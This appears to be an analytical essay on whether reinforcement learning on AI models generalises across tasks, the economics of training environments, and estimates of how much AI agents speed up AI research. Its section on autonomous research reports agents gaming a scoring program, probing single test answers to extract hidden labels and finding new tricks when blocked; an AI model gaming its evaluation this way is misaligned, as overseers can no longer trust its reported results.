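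More computation lets a developer train a model on rarer successes. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain a right answer. In groups of 160, which take ten times as much computation, 15 per cent do. But a problem with a tenth of that chance of success needs another tenfold increase in computation to give the same result. Reaching difficult problems this way takes a lot of computation, and using intermediate problems or a few worked solutions would often take less. Redwood Research thought at the time that the supply of useful RL environments was limiting larger runs more than computation was.

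Developers can also transfer what a model learns from reinforcement learning back into its base model. Tang and colleagues had their trained model solve problems again, kept the shortest correct solution to each, and removed the redundant parts. They fine-tuned the original base model on these solutions, then ran reinforcement learning again. On the 2026 AIME, the score rose from 84.2 per cent after the first run to 88.1 after the fine-tuning and 92.5 after the second run. On a harder competition from February 2026, it rose from 66.2 to 71.2 and then 78.1 per cent. These are single-attempt scores, so they show that the second cycle made the model more reliable. They don't show whether it could now solve anything that the first version would have missed in 1,024 attempts.

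## Do models improve broadly, or only on what they are trained on?

A round of training is more valuable if it also improves a model on tasks it wasn't trained on. If practice on one task helps with many others, a developer can cover much of the world's work with a modest number of training tasks. If it helps with nothing else, the developer has to collect data for every skill separately.

A new task can differ from the training tasks in several ways. Suppose a developer trains a model to fix small faults in computer programs. Fixing a fault that runs through twenty files is a harder version of the same task. Finding a fault and working out what it cost the company combines two skills that the model may have learned separately. Preparing a tax return is a task in a new field. In controlled experiments, training usually carries over well to harder versions, less well to new combinations of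 skills, and least reliably to new fields.

### Harder versions of a task

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in five simulated environments. They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the model succeeded before this training. They then trained one copy of the model on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones. The table gives both copies' success rates on hard test tasks.

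| Environment | Before training (%) | Trained on easy tasks (%) | Trained on hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| Trivia with a search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| Crafting items in a game | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Household tasks | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| Following instructions in a grid world | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

On average, training on easy tasks produced 88 per cent of the gain from training on hard ones. Some of this gain probably comes from learning how each environment works, such as which commands the shop accepts, and models can learn this just as well from easy tasks as from hard ones.

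Results vary more on mathematics problems, which have no such interface to learn. For *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues wrote programs that generate problems of adjustable difficulty. They trained the same Qwen model on difficulty levels 1 and 2, then tested it on level 3. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at levels 1 and 2 and by 53 points at level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at level 3 rose only from 6 to 10 per cent. At level 5 it stayed at 3 per cent, even when the researchers extended the training to level 4.

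The best recent evidence comes from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 expert-written programming tasks. The reward was the share of requirements the model met, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit lets a model learn even from tasks it never completes.

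The model improved on all six outside tests. One of them, SWE-Marathon, involves building complete software systems that experts estimate would take a person up to 400 hours. The training contained nothing on that scale, but the model completed 5 of the 20 systems, up from 1. On DeepSWE, which involves adding features to existing programs, its score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent.

Most of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the tests for the new feature. In the newly successful attempts that the researchers read, the trained model covered the whole specification and checked its work against the requirements. They conclude that it had learned to finish work, since it already had most of the programming knowledge. This habit helps with almost any long programming task, which may be why so few training tasks had such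 a wide effect. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they ran each test only once, so the exact gains are uncertain.

A change of tools, like a change of difficulty, can affect whether a model's gains carry over. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. The model in Mehta and colleagues' experiment improved under two harnesses it had not used in training. However, *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning had almost no benefit over ordinary fine-tuning on an unfamiliar harness. Two versions of it changed the success rate by −0.03 and +0.13 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

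### New combinations and new methods

If a model has 1,000 skills, there are 499,500 ways to pair them and about 166 million ways to choose three. No developer could train on every combination, so it matters a great deal whether models can combine skills they learned separately.

Sun and colleagues trained models on pairs of separate skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. They then tested the models on problems that needed both skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved the separate skills, but the improvement seldom carried over to the combined problems.

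A few examples of combining skills may be enough to change this. In the work with made-up arithmetic described earlier, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems that chain several calculations together. When fine-tuning included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on the longer ones brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning, but only when the training included two-function problems. Developers may therefore need to include some combined problems in training, but not every combination.

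The structure of a combination of skills also affects how easily a model learns it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training, as well as calculation structures they had never seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before lopsided ones such as 20 − (2 × (9 − (4 + 1))), and remained weak on expressions that nest towards the right, like the second one.

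Some problems need a method that is missing from the training data. Sun and colleagues wrote test problems that looked like the training problems but on which the familiar method failed or took far too long. For example, a model that had learned to find the roots of a polynomial by testing likely fractions was given a polynomial that required a clever substitution. After training, accuracy on most of these problems was still close to zero. On one type, the model had done unusually well before training, and training made it worse. These 2025 results come from models with 7 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about what the largest models can do now.

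### New fields

Xi and colleagues also trained the model in one environment and tested it in the other four. On average, its score rose by 41.5 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights, gained an average of 3.3 points in the others, so the larger model did not generalise more widely in this experiment. Training can also lower a model's score in another environment. After training in the grid world, the larger model's score on online shopping fell from 28.6 to 10.3 per cent.

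Training a model on one kind of written reasoning improves its performance on some other kinds but not all. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on algorithmic puzzles improved its algebra by 29.1 per cent and its geometry by 22.3 per cent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.1 to 24.1 per cent but made its programming worse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), mathematics improved after training in any of four fields, while logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles.

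*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation for this pattern. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields, but improved much less at logic, simulation and questions about tables. The paper attributes the difference to pretraining, which includes far more material on the first group, so that reinforcement learning in almost any field can bring out knowledge the model already has. If this is right, an improvement in mathematics after training on something else is weak evidence that a skill has transferred between fields. The explanation also suggests that transfer will be poorest in the kinds of work that people seldom write down.

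The same training data can have opposite effects on different models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. With one training problem x and one new problem x′, a simplified version of their result is

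p_new(z | x′) ∝ p_old(z | x′) × [p_new(z | x) / p_old(z | x)]^c

where p(z | x) is the probability that the model chooses strategy z for problem x, and c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose the model starts out choosing algebra and exhaustive search equally often on both problems, and training raises algebra to 90 per cent on x. The odds in favour of algebra on x go from 1:1 to 9:1. If c is 0.5, the odds on x′ become 9^0.5, or 3:1, so the model now chooses algebra 75 per cent of the time.

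If only algebra works on the new problem, and the model carries it out correctly, the model's success rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but if only search works, it falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The training changes the model's behaviour equally in both cases, but it helps only if the new problem calls for the same strategy as the training problem.

Long tasks in different fields may share more strategies. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved programming. The model's success rate rose from 10 to 27.5 per cent on 40 held-out office tasks, and from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test that uses real software projects.

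The trained model also ran formal tests in 73 per cent of its programming attempts, up from 38 per cent, and added about a quarter as much code as before. These changes fit the idea that it had learned to check its work and keep to the goal, as in the coding experiment. The model solved 77 programming tasks that it had previously failed, but it must also have failed about 35 that it had previously solved, because a net gain of 5.8 points on 731 tasks is only about 42 tasks.

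The experiment didn't include a model trained on software tasks for comparison, so it doesn't show how training on office tasks compares with training on software directly. The researchers, who also work for Surge AI, first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement may come from imitating Kimi's working habits. The experiment is still one of the clearest examples of training in one field improving performance on long tasks in another.

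### Is progress mostly better data?

If models carry little over from one field to another, their broad recent improvement needs another explanation. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of it came from data aimed at the tasks developers care about. Researchers usually divide AI progress into more computation and better algorithms, and count better data under algorithms. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes most of the difference to the training data.

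Millidge compares recent models to a child whose parents have prepared it from birth for one exam. That child will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen similar questions. Millidge also compares the models to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as explicit rules. Developers now pay specialists for worked examples and train models to imitate them. Millidge argues that if models still need so many examples, they lack some essential ability to learn, and that covering every human skill this way would be slow and expensive. Millidge calls the argument "just vibes" and proposes testing it by combining old and new training recipes with old and new data.

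*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment that paired published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

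That split is rough. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but the article's yearly figure for both improvements together implies only about 15, so the separate gains don't simply multiply. The experiment also used very small models, and the article suggests that careful data selection may matter less for large ones. Better designs made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at a fixed small scale can't show.

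The research organisation Epoch AI is less certain how much of the progress comes from better model designs and how much from other sources, such as better data. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At ten times a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a millionfold improvement, which seems too much for changes in design alone. One explanation is better data, and another is that some designs help more as models grow. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, the transformer's advantage over an older kind of network rose from 6.3 times to 26 times as the training computation increased thirtyfold. Some of the progress that appears to come from new ideas may therefore come from using a few older ones at a larger scale.

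Epoch AI thinks both explanations play a part but isn't sure that either accounts for the numbers. It notes that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data.

Models could generalise well even if most progress comes from data. The newer collections in the pretraining experiment consist mainly of better-filtered web pages, and nobody had to write examples for each skill on the test. Millidge's conclusion also depends on the claim that useful data has to target each task separately.

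Leandro von Werra's *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* makes that claim more directly. The "jagged frontier" means that a model may excel at one task and do poorly at another that seems no harder. Von Werra sees "no notable signs of generalization" and traces models' strengths and weaknesses to the data available. Software developers have left an enormous public record, including about 500 million accepted changes to shared code each year. Alibaba gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematics for one family of models. Scientific data is harder to collect, because published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions that led to the results.

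This history fits von Werra's view but can't establish it. Programming and mathematics have plenty of data, but they also have automatic checks and researchers working hard on them, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. The claim that models don't generalise notably is also too strong, since training on 363 office tasks improved a model's programming in the newer experiments.

### The market for training environments

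AI companies spend heavily on individual skills. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. According to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, a website replica used to train agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A developer can reuse each replica for later models.

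Task writers often start with something that current models can't do. For its office tasks, Surge AI aimed for realistic work that strong models could not complete reliably and that covered many kinds of failure. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for defending against malicious instructions, told Transformer that expanding such work too quickly would "just produce slop".

People remain the main expense. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the specialists, according to a financial document summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments, in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor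 buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

We can't tell from rising spending whether training generalises. A developer has to buy many environments if each one teaches a single skill, but it also has good reason to buy them if each one improves many skills. Developers could find out. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that they now measure the return on the data they buy, partly by training with and without it, and drop suppliers whose data is poor, but they seldom publish the results.

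The quality of problems is hard to judge, even in well-known sets. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using a popular set of programming problems after checking 138 of them and finding serious faults in 59 per cent.

### What would it cost to cover a million tasks?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on generalisation. Suppose models can't yet do a million kinds of task, and an engineer needs a week to build an environment that fixes one of them. With 50 working weeks in a year,

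engineer-years = number of tasks / (50 × r)

where r is the number of tasks that each environment fixes, including the one it was built for.

| Tasks fixed per environment (r) | Environments needed | Engineer-years | Time for 5,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 4 years |
| 3 | 333,000 | 6,700 | 16 months |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 weeks |

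Computing costs fall in the same proportion. Mechanize, which sells environments, assumes in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that each task is attempted 64 times, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Training on a task once would therefore cost $480, and training on it five times would cost $2,400. At five uses per task, the computation would cost $2.4 billion for a million tasks and $240 million for 100,000.

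The calculation assumes that no two environments fix the same task. If each environment fixed ten tasks at random, covering 95 per cent of the million would take about 300,000 environments, or 6,000 engineer-years, because later environments would mostly fix tasks that earlier ones had already fixed. This is a good reason for developers to test the latest model before choosing each new environment, so that they build environments only for tasks it still fails.

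The experiments give only a rough idea of r. In Xi and colleagues' five environments, training in one added 41.5 points there and a total of about 14 points across the other four, equivalent to r = 1.3. But a small gain in almost every other environment can raise r more than a large gain in a few similar ones. If training in one environment added 3.4 points in each of 1,000 others, and the gains from training in different environments added up, r would be above 80.

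The value of r could also change as models improve. If each generation of models learns more from an environment than the last, every skill will take less work to train, rather than the same amount as it would with a constant r, and slow progress will accelerate. Some skills may also take longer than a week of engineering, and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, argues that the data for many of them doesn't exist yet.

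### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index provides some of the best evidence that models now improve across many kinds of work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients have paid for, and the score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

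A rise of this size is hard to explain if every project needs its own training data, because freelance clients want many different things and a program usually can't check whether a client would accept the result. But developers were also buying much more training data during those 13 months, and they may have bought environments for the software and document types freelancers use most. Developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't tell which projects resembled the training tasks.

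Greater reliability could account for much of the change. Suppose a project has 20 parts, the agent has to get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same on each. A score of 2.5 per cent then corresponds to a success rate of 83 per cent on each part, and a score of 41.3 per cent to 96 per cent. The agents may have needed better habits of checking and finishing their work rather than many new skills. Surge AI's two experiments seem to have taught those habits. If so, the improvement is a form of generalisation, because the same habits help with very different projects.

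The index is therefore stronger evidence about the pace of progress than about its cause. The rise took developers about a year, whether they achieved it through generalisation, targeted data or both. That counts against the view that progress across many kinds of work has to be slow.

### Proofs of open problems

AI proofs of famous open problems show more clearly that models can go beyond their training data, because there was no existing proof to learn from. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.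 The small models in Sun and colleagues' experiment almost never managed this kind of step.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude's approach but said that Claude was far ahead by the end. Because a person helped choose the direction, it is harder to tell how much of the new method came from the model.

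A similar question arises over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof is correct, but there is a dispute over where the idea came from. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

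These results also come from mathematics, the field best suited to heavy training, since a proof checker can test attempts even at problems that no one has solved. Mathematics is an unusually good case for r because the same checker works for prime numbers, fluid flow and optimisation, so developers don't have to build a new one for each branch.

The proofs are therefore evidence of both generalisation and intensive training. They show that models can find methods nobody has taught them, at least where they can make many attempts and check each one reliably. They are much weaker evidence that a model trained on mathematics will become good at law or management. In the month Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on nearly three in five freelance projects.

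## How much are AI agents speeding up AI research now?

Besides writing training data, AI agents can speed up progress by doing some of the research that produces the next model. Estimates of the effect run from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because people use "speed-up" for four different quantities:

- Time saved on a task is the difference AI makes to one piece of work. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts this at two to three days of normal work.
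- Output per researcher covers everything a person gets done, including work that AI doesn't help with.
- The rate of capability progress is how fast a company's models improve, which also depends on computation and data.
- Fully autonomous research is research in which agents choose what to try, run the experiments and judge the results without human direction.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

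The most direct measurement of capability progress inside a frontier company comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR had 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and data efficiency, internal surveys and code counts, and it held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

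Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also weighed other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

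Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models that the public can't use. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026 with steady progress otherwise. Anthropic's published examples of the length of task its models can complete, measured by how long a person would take, also show no acceleration up to that point. The length grew 22-fold in the year from March 2024, from four minutes to an hour and a half, and eightfold in the next year, to 12 hours.

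METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, though computation may still be contributing to progress at the same rate as before. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's contribution.

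Causes other than AI agents probably mattered more to AI progress in late 2025. Anthropic said that the staff responsible for the large improvement in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, had made the advances without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this statement and the company's admission that it could not give the public much evidence for it.

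People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR understands that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the doubling reflects people working with AI rather than AI working alone.

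METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computation for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back much in the next 12 months. This counts against progress stalling soon for lack of data. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

The measurement could also be misleading. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on these may have been faster than on other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further.

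Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement more than METR considers ideal. The findings also cover only one company.

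### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

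An average can also hide a wide spread. The LessWrong forum user wunan quotes a reaction to an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of 2x but a mean of more than 3x. A few very high answers can pull the mean above the median.

People can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

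The slowdown result is now out of date, since the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) published new data in a February progress report, but it could not repeat the trial in the same form because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI, according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026). Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so a trial without them would understate the benefit. Engineers and researchers surveyed by METR estimated their own gain from AI at around 2 times.

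The overestimate in the 2025 trial is too small to explain the twelvefold figure. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but their actual speed was 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their real gain is about 8 times, still far above 2.

The wording of survey questions also matters. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. In its own survey, METR (2026) asks separately about gains in speed and in the value of the work, which can differ a great deal. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites these fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have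 done, so the time saved is a poor measure of their value to its research.

Even an accurate twelvefold gain on some tasks would produce a much smaller gain overall. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI helps with, and s is how much faster that part becomes. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, a job that took 100 hours takes 50 hours for the unchanged half and about 4 for the other. The overall speed-up is 100/54.2, or 1.85.

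| Share of work that AI speeds up | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 5.71 | 9.17 | 10 |

In the first row, doubling the speedup on half the work from 6 to 12 times raises the overall speed by only 8 per cent. Staff could therefore truthfully report twice the gain they reported a few months earlier while the company hardly sped up. Anthropic has already met this problem, with code reviewers becoming a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code.

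*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is only part of the labour in research, and better algorithms also require computation for experiments. Algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and spending on data.

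Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for the effect of faster researchers on research and development:

overall speed-up = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computation)^0.45

With the same amount of computation, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Together, the three adjustments can reduce a 12-fold speedup to about 2-fold. Suppose the staff's figure applies to the tasks they use AI for, and the real speedup on those tasks is 8-fold. If those tasks make up 80 per cent of the work, Amdahl's law gives 3.3, and Greenblatt's formula reduces that to 1.9. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the share of work. If the share were 50 per cent, the result would be 1.4.

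The two figures also use different baselines. Staff compared their work with working without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period when staff were already using AI.

### What eight times as much code implies

Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with polls. In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the new code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

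Kwa tried to work out how large the real gain was. The quantity of interest, "researcher uplift", is how much faster researchers would have to work at everything to have the same effect as AI. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a product of code and other work:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa assumes was half. If AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

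This formula lets researchers make up for a lack of one kind of work with more of another. For instance, they might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Amdahl's law assumes that they can't. A more general formula covers both cases:

uplift = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and σ measures how easily code can replace other work. Setting σ to zero gives Amdahl's law. But in that case researchers would need code and other work in fixed proportions, and would spend most of the time they saved on the other work. Even with instant coding, they would produce at most twice as much code as before, not eight times. Kwa therefore rejects that case and calculates what the eightfold increase implies for other values of σ.

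| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Speed-up in coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, engineers spend less time coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce so much code. If code is a good substitute, they choose to spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

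The larger uncertainty is about the code itself. AI may help more with unimportant code than with important code, which would lower Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers who used AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Taking a middle value of 1.83 cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Engineers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because they enjoy it.

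Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. Several modest discounts together could bring it well below 2. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains has no research value, then useful code has increased by a factor of 2.7 and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, and including it would raise the estimate.

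An uplift of 2.5 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.7 in Greenblatt's formula. That is close to what METR's figures imply for AI's contribution, although Kwa's estimate is for the spring and METR's is for October. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. An uplift of 2.5 is consistent with that, because faster researchers still have to share limited computing power.

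### Research without human direction

Agents work best on their own when a program can score their work. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The agent can time every version and run a fixed set of correctness checks, so it finds out at once whether a change has helped. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up in real training.

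Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave agents a whole research problem. They asked how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by

(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy)

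A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model that taught it, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. This let them test many ideas and also cheat. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. They also changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

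The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it, so some of the progress was real. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added half a point, which could have been chance. The agents improved faster and scored higher when people assigned each one a different research direction to start from. Agents left to choose for themselves soon converged on a few directions, such as self-training.

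A scoring program doesn't guarantee success, however. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prominent research papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts. An agent based on GPT-5 could run the scripts to check its progress, but it beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 attempts. In that attempt, it also beat the method the paper's human authors had invented. The agents had at most a day on a single chip and a small budget for running the model, so the test is weak evidence about newer models run on budgets of thousands of dollars.

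AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a 2026 test in which no program could score the answer. The researchers asked the writers of two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents could run experiments and ask an AI reviewer for comments, but they had no reliable way to check whether their research was good. The original writers rejected both of the agents' papers.

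The agents proposed some directions that impressed the authors, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The AI reviewer had raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. They failed partly because they used this feedback poorly.

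Two papers are a very small sample. The original authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the questions. The researchers who designed the test are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress, though they recruited collaborators with other views. Some of the failures were in managing time and money, and better software around the model might help with those.

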